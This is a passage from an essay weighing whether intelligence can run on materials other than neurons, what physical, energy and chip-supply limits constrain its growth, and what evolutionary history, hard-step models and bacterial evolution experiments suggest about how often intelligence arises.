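Thagard acknowledged that this argument isn't strictly deductive, because A can depend on B, and B on C, without A depending on C. He took "A depends on B" to mean that changes in B cause important changes in A. He concluded only that substrate independence fails in important real cases, and he didn't think this made artificial intelligence impossible.

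Thagard's evidence came from both brains and computers. The human brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's weight but uses about 20 percent of its energy, so our ancestors could support larger brains only when they got more energy from food, probably by cooking it. Still, the brain runs on only about 20 watts. He cited an estimate that an artificial neural network as large as a human brain would need half a gigawatt on the computers of the time, 25 million times as much. Brain-like chips are far more energy-efficient than ordinary ones. IBM's TrueNorth, for example, runs a million artificial neurons on 70 milliwatts.

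The best reply is that a system can depend on having some material without depending on a particular one. A car needs a physical source of energy, such as petrol or a battery. The choice affects its range and running costs, but either kind of car can make an ordinary trip. Thagard's premises show that materials affect how well and how efficiently a system thinks. To refute the claim that intelligence can run in different materials, he would have to find an ability that only one material can support with reasonable resources.

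TrueNorth is also made of silicon, so it is weak evidence for his claim too. If two silicon chips differ enormously in energy use, the cause is how engineers arranged the silicon. And a useful system may not need to simulate a whole brain. Ostrovsky estimates that a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours to answer a 100-word message, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. A human brain uses that much in 108 seconds, and the whole body, which the brain needs to function, uses it in about 22 seconds. AI agents that work on long tasks use much more, but for short written answers, silicon and brain tissue are already close enough in energy use to compete.

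Thagard also objected to Chalmers's thought experiment in which surgeons replace a brain's neurons one at a time with circuits that behave identically. Chips are larger than the groups of neurons they would replace, they run at different speeds, and they need electricity where neurons use glucose. Thagard compared the chips to mechanical hearts, which surgeons first implanted in 1982 and decades later still used only as temporary replacements. These are serious problems for putting a silicon brain in a human skull, but a data centre doesn't have to fit in a skull or run on glucose.

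### Knowledge that dies with the hardware

Different digital computers can run the same program because engineers designed them to. As Kleiner explains, each type of processor has an instruction set, a specified list of operations that every processor of that type must carry out. Programmers can rely on this list and ignore the small physical differences between chips.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, notes in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023) that digital computers can run exactly the same model on physically different hardware, but need a lot of energy and very precise manufacturing to do so. A computer that learns could instead use low-power analog circuits and take advantage of the quirks of its own hardware, much as biology does. It would need a way of learning that exploits those quirks without an accurate description of them, and what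 it learned would be useless on any other machine. Hinton calls this mortal computation, because it "dies with the hardware".

A baker who uses the same old oven every day may learn to set the dial to 190 degrees to get 200, and to turn the loaves because the back is hotter. These habits suit that oven, but someone who copied the dial setting in another oven could spoil the bread by correcting for a fault that oven doesn't have.

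Mortal computation limits the copying of knowledge more than it limits where intelligence can exist. A second machine could perform as well as the first, but it would have to learn for itself or from a teacher, as people do. Digital copies, Hinton points out, can share knowledge efficiently. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, plans to run its models on at least 160,000 Huawei chips but, according to TechNode (2026), currently has no plans to train models on them. This plan works only because a digital model can learn on one set of chips and run on another.

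Being able to copy a trained model can make up for a lot of the energy wasted in training it. A brain running at 20 watts uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in twenty years, roughly what an average American household uses in four months. Ostrovsky reports that training the final version of xAI's Grok 4 took as much energy as powering a town of 4,000 Americans for a year. That is thousands of times what the brain uses, but every new brain has to learn for twenty years, while a company can train a model once and run many copies. Portability therefore matters most for the growth of intelligence, because it lets each machine start with what earlier ones learned.

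*Mortal Computation* (2023) suggests that AI with the full range of human abilities may have to give up this portability. That may prove true of machines that have to run on very little power, such as small robots. But digital models already do many kinds of intellectual work, and nobody has identified an ability that only mortal hardware can support.

The claim that intelligence can run in different materials therefore looks right for neurons and silicon, but two examples don't show that *any* material would work. A network of cogs or rolls of toilet paper might carry out the right computation in principle, but it would fall apart long before finishing.

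### A limit that applies to every material

Turning to growth, at least one limit is the same in neurons, silicon and anything else that stores a bit. Suppose a memory cell holds either a 0 or a 1, and a computer resets it to 0 without keeping a record of what was there. Two possible states have become one. Physics doesn't let the information about the old value simply disappear, so it has to pass into the surroundings, and it does so as heat. The least energy this can take is the minimum that Landauer found, known as Landauer's limit:

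E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per degree, and T is the temperature in kelvins. The natural logarithm of 2 is about 0.693. At a room temperature of 300 kelvins (27°C), the minimum is

1.38 × 10^−23 × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10^−21 joules

That is about three billionths of a trillionth of a joule. The formula has no term for the material, so replacing silicon with another material can't lower the limit.

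Cooling a computer to 3 kelvins would reduce the minimum energy needed to erase a bit to about a hundredth of its room-temperature value. On a warm planet, though, even a perfect refrigerator would use all the energy that the cold chips saved. A machine could avoid the limit by erasing nothing, but it would need more memory to store every intermediate result, or more time to run its calculations backwards and clear them.

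Today's machines use far more energy than Landauer's limit requires. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that SpaceXAI's data centre of that name in Memphis, Tennessee, can perform 2.2 × 10^21 simple operations (on 8-bit numbers) per second with 946 megawatts for its computing equipment. That comes to 4.3 × 10^−13 joules per operation, about 150 million times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. Even if each operation has to erase a hundred bits, the energy used per operation could still fall a millionfold.

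The brain also seems to use far more energy than Landauer's limit requires. At that limit, its 20 watts would be enough for about 7 × 10^21 erasures a second. If Moravec was right that a brain does the equivalent of 100 trillion instructions a second, that would allow 70 million erasures per instruction. By his figure, the brain is only about twice as efficient per operation as Colossus 2, although an instruction and an 8-bit operation aren't quite the same. If the brain does a thousand times as much as he thought, it is about 2,000 times as efficient.

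These numbers support Chalmers's view that physics would eventually stop an intelligence explosion, but probably only after it had gone far beyond human ability. They are little help in estimating how soon growth might stop, because energy supplies and factories can limit it long before it reaches physical limits.

### Electricity and chips

The research group Epoch AI tracks data centres using satellite images and permits. Its *AI data centers* (2026) reports that since 2024 the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, while the record for power has doubled every ten. At those rates, capacity would double ten times in 70 months, with more electricity accounting for seven of those doublings and greater efficiency for three.

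Smart was right that each computation keeps needing less energy, but total energy use has been rising anyway. Efficiency doubles about every two years at these rates, so a millionfold improvement would take roughly 40 years. Electricity could become scarce much sooner. Data centres of all kinds use about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026). Six doublings would take that to 96 percent of today's supply. Ostrovsky estimates that the power needs of AI data centres have been doubling about once a year.

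AI already uses tens of gigawatts worldwide, while all human brains together use about 160. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projected that if trends continued, the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 would need two million chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts. The largest power plant in the United States can generate about 7. Companies could spread the demand across connected data centres in different places. Ostrovsky expects the United States to find the power, because gas turbines are quick to install and electricity costs little compared with chips. SpaceXAI, then called xAI, brought one 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days.

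In China, chips are the scarce input. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Ben Cottier of Epoch AI estimated that one of the country's largest AI data centres has only 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. The table combines the figures for Colossus 2 with those in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). Its unit of computing power is the H100, a chip that Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

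| | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power (H100 equivalents) | 81,000 | 1,112,000 |
| Power for computing equipment | 170 MW | 946 MW |
| Estimated cost | $6.4 billion | $35.8 billion |
| Watts per H100 equivalent | about 2,100 | about 850 |
| Cost per H100 equivalent | about $79,000 | about $32,000 |

Colossus 2 has about 14 times the computing power of Horinger because it has 5.6 times the electrical power and gets 2.5 times as much computing out of each watt. If Horinger had equally efficient chips and its current electricity supply, it would have 18 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 instead of 7 percent.

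These are rough estimates. *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, an article on the Spanish technology site Xataka, explains that Epoch AI estimated Horinger's power from the size of its cooling equipment and its chips from Huawei's sales. The efficiency gap therefore partly reflects an assumption about the chips rather than a measurement at the site. Epoch AI (2026) puts about 80 percent of its power estimates within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If the power estimates for both sites were wrong by that much in opposite directions, Colossus 2 could still have nearly three times the power of Horinger.

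Huawei's chip supply limits how much computing power it can add. In a report on the company's plans, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Together, Huawei's chips will provide less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's. The main shortage is in high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor. Huawei partly compensates by linking 384 chips into one fast system, while Nvidia links 72. But TechNode reports that DeepSeek's planned site, also in Inner Mongolia, will have to wait for Huawei to make enough chips.

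Both data centres run on silicon, so the comparison can't tell us whether silicon is a better or worse material for intelligence. It shows how much depends on working the material well. Nvidia's manufacturer can fit about twice as many transistors into the same area as Huawei's can, and American export controls keep the most advanced chip-making machines out of China. So the limits that matter at Horinger come from factories, memory supplies and a political decision, and cheap electricity doesn't remove them. (A fourteenfold difference in computing power also isn't a fourteenfold difference in intelligence.)

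A defender of Smart could answer that engineers are already working around these limits. Huawei plans to stack layers of circuits to make up for its larger transistors, much as Kurzweil expected the industry to do once transistors stopped shrinking. But its first AI chips of this kind are due in 2030, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have stacked circuits with much smaller transistors two years earlier. A new method can raise a limit, but the old limit holds until someone has developed the method, paid for it and built the factory.

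So the claim that growth is free of the limits of *every* material fails. It is much more plausible that growth can continue past the limits of neurons, since silicon is far from Landauer's limit and its makers keep improving it. But those makers are still largely people, so growth in silicon still depends on neurons.

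## What the history of life shows about how often intelligence evolves

Chips can take over from neurons only on a planet where some animal has learned to make them. On Earth, that took about four billion years of evolution. The inevitability claim implies that most planets with suitable conditions and enough time would produce such an animal. We know of no other inhabited planet, so the evidence has to come from Earth's history, in which some traits evolved repeatedly and others only once.

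### Replaying the tape of life

In his 1989 book *Wonderful Life*, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the "tape of life" to an early date and letting it run again. He focused on the Cambrian period, about 500 million years ago, when most of the main animal body plans appeared alongside many strange creatures that later died out. *Convergent evolution as natural experiment* (Powell and Mariscal, 2015) explains that Gould thought no biologist could have picked the survivors by looking at how complex, specialized or common each animal was. If survival was largely a matter of chance, a replay would have left different body plans and therefore different descendants. Gould thought the human mind would probably never arise again, even in a thousand replays.

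Simon Conway Morris, who had studied the same Cambrian fossils, reached the opposite conclusion. He argued that organisms can survive in only a limited number of ways, and that natural selection repeatedly leads unrelated lineages to the same ones. Insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats all evolved flight separately. *The non-prevalence of humanoids?* (Conway Morris, 2003), a chapter of his book *Life's Solution*, discusses ants that farm and wage war. According to Nautilus' *If the world began again would life as we know it exist*, he believes that if our ancestors had never evolved large brains, dolphins or crows might have done so and taken our place.

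Convergence is the independent evolution of similar traits, and contingency is the dependence on accidents that Gould described. Both men accepted that convergence and contingency occur. Powell and Mariscal add that evolution could be repeatable within one branch of life but not across the whole tree. Close relatives inherit nearly the same genes and the same way of building an embryo, so they may keep producing the same few variations. Gould's view predicts this, because he thought the surviving body plans constrained everything that came later. A long list of convergences therefore isn't enough to refute him. The most important cases are convergences between lineages that separated before the mechanisms behind the trait evolved.

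The answer also depends on the point in the history of life from which we imagine evolution running again. Complex animals might nearly always evolve intelligence eventually, even if complex animals were themselves very unlikely to evolve. In that case intelligence would be almost inevitable from half a billion years ago, but not from the origin of life.

### One species in fifty billion

The palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson argued from contingency long before Gould. In *The Nonprevalence of Humanoids* (Simpson, 1964), he multiplied four probabilities. He thought the chance of suitable planets was fair, the chance of life on them lower but appreciable, the chance that this life would evolve in a predictable way exceedingly small, and the chance that it would lead to humanoids almost negligible.

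By "humanoid" Simpson meant any organism intelligent enough to communicate with us, whatever its body looked like. But he defended his last probability by discussing the chance of duplicating *man*, which is much less likely because it would require a planet with essentially the same history as ours. Similarly, a traveller who leaves London at random is very unlikely to follow one particular route to the sea, but could easily get there by another.

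The astronomer Carl Sagan made this objection in a 1995 exchange with the biologist Ernst Mayr, reprinted as *A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan* (Mayr and Sagan, 1996). Sagan was looking for the "functional equivalent" of humans, meaning any creature that could build and operate a radio telescope. He argued that each path to such a creature might be unlikely, but that there could be a great many of them.

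Mayr replied that perhaps 50 billion species had lived on Earth and only one had founded a civilization. High intelligence had evolved only once, while eyes had evolved independently scores of times. He suggested that either natural selection doesn't favour high intelligence, since millions of species get along fine without it, or it is extraordinarily hard to acquire. Brains use a lot of energy, and one theory held that our ancestors could develop large ones only after leaving the trees, which freed mothers' arms to carry helpless babies.

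Mayr's figure doesn't support his conclusion. If each species has a one-in-50-billion chance of founding a civilization, and a planet produces 50 billion species, then the expected number of civilizations per planet is one, and the chance of at least one is about 63 percent. Sagan argued that if we can extrapolate from Earth, we should expect a planet with this many species to produce a civilization well within its star's lifetime, and if we can't, the one-in-50-billion argument fails.

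But Sagan's first option is no more reliable than Mayr's count, because anyone able to count would find at least one intelligent species on their own planet, even if the true chance per species were one in a trillion trillion.

### Clever animals

Several groups of animals have some of the abilities that people once considered uniquely human. In 2002 Alex Weir, Jackie Chappell and Alex Kacelnik reported a test in which New Caledonian crows had to lift a small bucket of food out of a tube. One crow, Betty, bent a straight piece of wire into a hook and retrieved the bucket in nine out of ten trials. Researchers later saw wild-caught crows of the same species bend twigs, so she may not have invented the technique during the test. Octopuses can learn by watching each other. In 1992 Graziano Fiorito and Pietro Scotto had octopuses watch a trained one attack either a red ball or a white one. The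 observers then mostly attacked the ball of the same colour, although nobody had rewarded them for it.

Diana Reiss and Lori Marino reported in 2001 that two bottlenose dolphins used a mirror to inspect marks on parts of their bodies they couldn't otherwise see. Irene Pepperberg taught a grey parrot called Alex to name colours and shapes and to say whether two objects differed. Sagan mentioned Kanzi, a bonobo that had learned to make stone tools.

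These animals are only distantly related. Birds and humans last shared an ancestor about 310 million years ago, and it had a small brain for its size. Octopuses and humans last shared an ancestor about 600 million years ago, and it was probably a tiny marine worm. By Powell and Mariscal's standard, the octopus is the better evidence against Gould, because the worm was far from being able to solve problems.

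The astrobiologist Charles Lineweaver (2007), in *Paleontological Tests*, doubts that even such cases are independent. He notes that animals that evolved eyes separately had been distinct for only about an eighth of the history of life. For the rest, they shared ancestors, from which they inherited the same biochemistry and many of the same genetic switches. He compares them to craftsmen sharing a workshop, tools and materials. Life on another planet would not share this inheritance, so we can't assume that it would evolve the same features.

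The octopus and the crow share less than their years of common ancestry suggest, because for most of that time their ancestors were single cells. But both inherited nerve cells, which may be the hard part to evolve. The octopus shows that a very simple nervous system can develop into a problem-solving one more than once, but not that life tends to produce nervous systems. Plants and fungi have been evolving for as long as we have, and neither has developed one.

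### Where nobody built a telescope

Lineweaver accepts Sagan's radio telescope as the test of human-like intelligence and argues that only one species has passed it because evolution doesn't converge on that kind of intelligence. He calls the opposite view the Planet of the Apes Hypothesis, after the 1968 film in which other apes take over once humans have lost the ability to speak. If there were a niche for human-like intelligence, he argues, separate species should have moved into it on separate continents, but this didn't happen. Australia, for example, had been an island continent for more than 30 million years when people arrived by sea, and evolution there had produced kangaroos and clever parrots but no toolmaking civilization.

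How much this counts against the inevitability claim depends on how fast intelligence is supposed to appear. If four continents were each isolated for 40 million years, and human-like intelligence arose on average once every 20 million years per continent, the chance that it would arise on none of them is about 1 in 3,000. If it took 200 million years on average, that chance is 45 percent. The absence of human-like intelligence on isolated continents is therefore strong evidence against a rapid, reliable trend but weak evidence against a slow one.

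Once one intelligent species has spread everywhere, it may also prevent others from establishing themselves. Sagan made this argument about civilizations, noting that Europeans destroyed the Aztecs, who might have built radio telescopes if left alone. Humans may likewise have driven the Neanderthals to extinction. This could explain why there is no second intelligent species now, but not why there was none 100 million years ago. In an exchange published by Scientific American, Richard Dawkins granted that if humanoids were close to inevitable, they should have evolved on Earth more than once. He concluded that they were fairly improbable.

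The answer depends on what people mean by intelligence. The ability to solve unfamiliar problems and learn from others has evolved several times, in animals as different as crows and octopuses, but the ability to build radio telescopes has evolved only once. Dolphins have had large brains for about 20 million years, Lineweaver points out, and have not built any, perhaps because they live underwater and have no hands. This explanation concerns bodies as much as minds, and it fits the entangled-cause view.

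Intelligence in the broad sense comes in degrees, and crows and octopuses have some of it. Counting them as intelligent supports the inevitability claim, because it suggests that intelligence evolves often. It is also evidence against local dominance, the claim that intelligence takes over wherever it appears, because crows don't determine what happens in a forest, nor octopuses on a reef. An advocate who counts these animals when arguing for inevitability can't leave them out when arguing for local dominance.

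### A climb or a spread

Frank Drake, who ran the first radio search for alien civilizations in 1960, told Lineweaver that the fossil record showed a steady increase in brain size, which even mass extinctions hadn't reversed. The main evidence was a graph by Harry Jerison, who spent decades measuring the skulls of living and fossil animals. Jerison divided the size of each animal's brain by the size expected for its body and called the result the encephalization quotient, or EQ. An average living mammal has an EQ of 1, and humans have about 8.

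Lineweaver objects that we chose to plot EQ because ours is the highest. Any species that is extreme in some trait has ancestors that were less extreme. Elephants could just as well plot nose length relative to body size. Their ancestors' noses get steadily shorter as we go back in time, so the graph would seem to show life evolving towards the trunk.

A real rise in average brain size can occur even if evolution doesn't favour larger brains. In a simple model, sixteen lineages all start at level 0, the smallest brain that works. In each round, half of the lineages at each level move up one level and the other half move down one, except at level 0, where the other half stay.

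| Round | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Average level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1.19 |

The average and the maximum both rise only because the wall at level 0 blocks downward moves, which are half the possible moves for any lineage next to it. Lineages away from the wall are equally likely to move up or down. This is a passive trend. In a driven trend, lineages away from the wall also move up more often than down. If three-quarters of the moves went up, the average after four rounds would be 2.4, and fewer than two of the sixteen lineages would be left at level 0.

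The palaeobiologist Daniel McShea proposed three tests in the 1990s for telling the two apart:

- **The minimum.** A push usually raises the smallest values as well as the largest, while a passive spread leaves some lineages at the bottom.
- **Ancestors and descendants.** Away from the wall, increases should outnumber decreases if there is a push and roughly equal them if there isn't.
- **Subgroups.** A passive spread has a long upper tail because the wall cuts off the lower one. A subgroup that evolved far from the wall should therefore be roughly symmetrical, unless something is pushing it too.

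The trend in vertebrate brain size looks passive on the minimum test, because fish and amphibians still have small brains for their bodies. Lineweaver notes that most of the groups on Jerison's graph kept about the same EQ after separating from our lineage.

The second test is harder to apply to that graph. Three of the groups that branched off rose (birds, dolphins, and the hoofed mammals and carnivores) and none fell, which might suggest a push. But some lines on the graph represent one species and others thousands, and averaging over thousands hides the decreases. Lineweaver expects that a graph of every species would show some rising, some falling and most staying the same.

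The evidence for whales is better. In 2004 Marino, McShea and Mark Uhen compared the brains of 36 fossil species with those of living toothed whales, covering 47 million years. They found two large increases in relative brain size, one at the origin of toothed whales and the other at the origin of the group that includes dolphins. Body size decreased during the first, so bigger brains don't account for all of that increase. This pattern suggests strong selection in particular branches at particular times rather than steady pressure on all of them.

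A passive trend could still produce intelligence, because given enough rounds, some lineage wanders far from the wall. But random wandering is slow. The average level takes about a hundred times as many rounds to become ten times as high. If intelligence arises this way, its chances depend heavily on how long the planet lasts.

### What the dates imply

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that we appeared surprisingly late in the Sun's life. Evolution took roughly four and a half billion years to produce us, and the Sun will last about ten billion in total. The speed of evolution and the lifetime of a star depend on quite different processes, so one could easily have taken a thousand times longer than the other. If evolution usually took much less time than a star's lifetime, we should have appeared when the Earth was young. Carter concluded that it usually takes much longer, so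 most planets run out of time, and the few where intelligence does evolve tend to produce it late.

He explained the slowness by hard steps, transitions so unlikely that each would usually take longer than the planet stays habitable. Suppose n of them have to happen in order within a window of length T, and that once a step becomes possible, it happens at a constant average rate λ. The probability density for waiting times t₁, t₂ and so on is

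λ₁e^(−λ₁t₁) × λ₂e^(−λ₂t₂) × … × λₙe^(−λₙtₙ)

For a hard step, the average wait 1/λ is much longer than T. So λt is tiny for any wait that fits into the window, every exponential is close to 1, and the density is approximately

λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ

The waiting times have cancelled out, so among the planets where every step succeeds, all possible sets of dates are equally likely. It is as if someone had thrown n darts at random at a line of length T and numbered them from left to right.

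The darts cut the line into n + 1 pieces: the wait for the first step, the gaps between steps, and the time left at the end. To see that these pieces have the same average length, bend the line into a circle and treat the join as another dart. There are now n + 1 random points on a circle, and nothing distinguishes one arc from another. The arcs add up to T, so each has an average length of

T/(n + 1)

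The formula doesn't include the difficulty of the steps, so a step that takes 100 billion years on average leaves the same gap as one that takes 100 trillion. Harder steps do reduce the share of planets that succeed, which is λ₁λ₂…λₙ × Tⁿ/n!. If there are four steps and each takes 100 times as long as the window on average, about one planet in 2.4 billion completes all four.

Carter first thought there were only one or two hard steps, because he expected the Earth to remain habitable for as long as the Sun kept burning steadily. But the Sun is getting brighter, and later models suggested that complex life has only about a billion years left. With a window of 5.5 billion years, four hard steps would leave an average of 1.1 billion years after the last step, and five would leave 0.92 billion. Carter revised his estimate in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007).

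This is a loose estimate, because the time left on any one planet can be far from the average. The chance of having at least r years left is (1 − r/T)ⁿ. Intelligence has an 18 percent chance of arriving in the last billion years if there is a single hard step, and with twelve steps there is still a 9 percent chance of having a billion years or more left. The length of the window is also uncertain. In some models, complex life has another 1.9 billion years, which would fit two or three steps better.

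### Why our own existence is weak evidence

People often argue that intelligence can't be very unlikely, because here we are. Suppose that in one universe nine planets in ten produce intelligent life, and in another only one in ten billion does, but both have so many planets that some succeed. Everyone who wonders about the question, in either universe, lives on a planet that succeeded. The fact that ours did is exactly what we would observe in both cases, so it can't tell us which universe we are in. (It does count against intelligence being so rare that the universe would probably contain none at all.)

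The same problem weakens Sagan's argument about the origin of life. He noted that life appeared soon after asteroids stopped battering the young Earth, and inferred that life starts easily. But if intelligence required several more slow steps, only planets where life started early would have had time to produce intelligent observers, so we would expect to find an early start on Earth even if life rarely starts.

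Some philosophers disagree. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is evidence for theories that predict more observers. If a universe with ten civilizations and one with ten billion were otherwise equally plausible, you should be a billion times more confident of living in the second. This assumption would largely reverse Carter's conclusion, but many people hesitate to accept it because it would also favour any theory with enough observers, however strange.

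Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, turned Carter's argument into a calculation. They assumed a fixed list of steps and used their dates to estimate how long each would usually take. In their four-step version, life began by 3.8 billion years ago, complex cells by 1.8 billion and sexual reproduction by 1.2 billion, with language and intelligence arriving roughly now. They initially favored no order of magnitude for the average waiting times, allowing anything from a few minutes to ten billion billion years. They then corrected for the fact that nobody would exist to observe a failure.

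The table shows how much weight the calculation gives to different chances of completing all four steps while the Earth is habitable.

| Chance of producing intelligence | Weight before using the dates | Weight after using the dates |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 in 100 | 18% | 0.03% |
| More than 1 in a trillion | 39% | 1.4% |
| More than 1 in a trillion trillion | 71% | 11% |

The second column shows that the assumptions were already pessimistic before any fossil evidence was added, with 82 percent of the weight on a chance below 1 in 100. The dates then ruled out very fast steps, because with fast steps we would have evolved when the Earth was younger. The dates couldn't distinguish slow steps from nearly impossible ones, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that only the starting assumptions settle that. If those assumptions limited the average time for a step to about 4 billion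 years, half the weight would go to a chance above 1 in 10. The researchers consider that limit unreasonably low, given how little anyone knows about the origin of life.

We would learn much more about how hard complex cells are to evolve from finding that they arose twice independently than from dating their origin better. A second origin would rule out an average wait of more than a trillion years, which even proof that complex cells existed 3 billion years ago wouldn't do. Multicellular life has evolved more than 40 times, so it can't be a very hard step.

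### Steps that only look hard

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) propose in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* that there may be no hard steps. They examine the five most popular candidates: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans. Each seems to have happened once, but they suggest three reasons why a step might look unique without being improbable.

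One reason an evolutionary step can seem to have happened only once is that evidence of other cases has been lost. Over a billion years ago, a complex cell took in a photosynthetic bacterium, and that cell's descendants include all land plants. Biologists long thought this had happened only once, but an amoeba called *Paulinella* separately acquired a photosynthetic bacterium around 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with over 500,000 species of land plants. If a similarly small group had arisen in the distant past and died out, nobody would know about it.

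Another is competition, since the first organisms to release oxygen through photosynthesis may have filled the available space before any rival evolved a working version of the same chemistry. A successful group can also destroy the conditions that allowed it to arise. Life probably began without oxygen in the air, and photosynthesis later added it, so a second origin of life would now be much harder.

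Mills and colleagues answer Carter's puzzle about why humans arrived so late by arguing that the atmosphere had too little oxygen for us earlier. It had almost none until between 2.4 and 2.2 billion years ago, and reached something like today's level only 420 to 400 million years ago. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need at least 53 to 59 percent of the present amount, and open fires need about 88 percent. So humans could have lived here reliably for only the last 9 percent of the Earth's history.

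Carter had said it was hard to think of any reason for such a delay, and the slow rise of oxygen is a good one. But it replaces one coincidence with another. Oxygen took about four billion years to reach a level we could breathe, on a planet that will support complex life for between 5 and 6.5 billion years. If the chemistry of rocks and oceans is unrelated to the ageing of the Sun, there is no obvious reason for those two periods to be so similar. Mills and colleagues accept that the rise of oxygen could itself be unlikely, in which case the hard steps would be geological. They also suggest that other planets might oxygenate faster than Earth did.

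Oxygen explains why animals couldn't have appeared much earlier, but not why they appeared at all. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested a version of their model in which land vertebrates had to wait for oxygen and intelligence had to wait for land vertebrates. This made fast evolutionary steps more plausible, but the model still gave a probability of over 60 percent that the chance of intelligence evolving was less than 1 in a trillion.

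Astronomers may be able to test part of the disagreement by analysing the atmospheres of rocky planets around other stars. If many of the older planets have plenty of oxygen, neither photosynthesis nor the rise of oxygen is a hard step. If most of the atmospheres show no signs of life, that would support Carter's view.

Another test concerns red dwarfs, small stars that can burn for a trillion years. A window 200 times as long as ours makes completing four hard steps up to 1.6 billion times as likely. If planets around red dwarfs were as habitable as Earth, nearly all observers should live there. We don't, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues predict that something makes those planets far less suitable for complex life. Neither test would show how often animals go on to build telescopes.

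### The silence

At lunch one day in 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked where everybody was. Even slow ships could cross the galaxy in about 100 million years, and the galaxy is about 10 billion years old, so a single civilization that kept expanding would have had time to reach us many times over. The Fermi paradox is that we see no sign of one. In 1998 Hanson gave the name Great Filter to whatever stops dead matter from becoming a civilization that spreads across the galaxy. The filter could be a hard step in our past or a disaster in our future.

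Mills and colleagues point out that most people who search for alien signals aren't puzzled that they have found none, because they have examined so little of the sky at so few frequencies. The absence of alien settlers in our solar system is harder to dismiss, but it is evidence only about civilizations that keep expanding.

If intelligence arose on most suitable planets and then rearranged every region it could reach, the galaxy should look rearranged. We see no sign of this, which counts against the inevitability and local dominance claims both being true. Either claim could still be true alone, and Kurzweil kept only local dominance. Dick, despite his Intelligence Principle, thought that old machine civilizations might be quiet.

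Smart tried to keep both claims. His transcension hypothesis, published in 2012, extends MEST compression to whole civilizations. He argued that an advanced civilization would become ever smaller and denser until it ended up in something like a black hole. Such civilizations would turn inwards instead of spreading across the galaxy, so we wouldn't see them no matter how many there were.

An empty sky fits this hypothesis as well as it fits a galaxy with no other civilizations, but Smart made some predictions that could fail. If every civilization transcends, the radio and television signals that leak from a young one should always stop once it develops machine intelligence. He also expected the oldest civilizations to lie nearer the centre of the galaxy, so planets with signs of life should be rarer there than further out.

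The second prediction is a weak test, because exploding stars are more common towards the centre and could also leave fewer living planets there. The first would be a good test if we ever found signals to follow, although a civilization would also fall silent if it destroyed itself or switched to cables. Clear evidence of a very old civilization that had stayed in ordinary space and built across many star systems would challenge Smart's idea much more directly. But Smart allowed for rare "developmental failures" that resist transcension, and a single failure that kept expanding could fill the galaxy. He would need to say in advance how many such civilizations it would take to prove him wrong.

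## What evolution experiments show

Gould imagined rerunning the Earth's history, and biologists can do something similar with small populations that breed fast. They start several populations from the same ancestor, keep the conditions identical and count how many reach the same result. They can also report the failures, whereas a planet where intelligence never evolved would have no one to report that. Most of their findings bear on the inevitability claim.

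### Twelve populations of bacteria

In 1988 the microbiologist Richard Lenski started twelve identical populations of the bacterium *E. coli*. Every day his laboratory moves a little of each into fresh liquid, and every 500 generations it freezes a sample that can later be revived. The liquid contains a little glucose, which the bacteria eat, and plenty of citrate. *E. coli* normally can't feed on citrate when oxygen is present, because it can't bring the citrate into the cell.

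In *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) reported that for more than 30,000 generations none of the populations used the citrate, although billions of mutations had occurred in each. By generation 31,500 one population was feeding on it, and its numbers then rose several-fold. The change might have required a single, extremely rare mutation that could occur in any population at any time, or an ordinary mutation that worked only in cells with certain earlier mutations.

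Frozen samples let Blount and colleagues test whether the mutation was merely rare. If it was, old and recent cells should be equally likely to produce it. They found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, and none among 9 trillion cells descended from 60 bacteria of the first 15,000 generations. Bacteria from later generations evolved the ability again significantly more often. The team concluded that some earlier mutation, present by generation 20,000, had made the ability more likely to evolve.

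So the outcome was repeatable from a late starting point but not from the beginning. At that late stage, the exact mutation didn't matter much. Of 19 citrate users that evolved in replays, eight had duplicated the same gene as the original citrate user, and the other eleven had different mutations.

Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, noted that after 30 years citrate use had still evolved in only one of the twelve populations. The objection to Mayr's one species in 50 billion also applies to reading this result as evidence for contingency, because an outcome that is unlikely in any one lineage can be close to certain on a planet with a great many lineages.

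The odds also depend on how strongly selection favors the change. Lenski's bacteria get fresh glucose every day, and one population took 31,500 generations to evolve the ability to use citrate. When other microbiologists made citrate the main food, dozens of cultures evolved to use it, some in as few as 12 generations. Anyone who says that a trait is inevitable "under suitable conditions" therefore has to say how strongly those conditions favor it.

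Repeatability and contingency can occur in the same experiment. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion* (2024) reports that starving populations evolved in very similar ways, although many of the beneficial mutations helped only because of earlier ones. If the earlier mutations are themselves highly repeatable, this dependence adds little unpredictability to the result.

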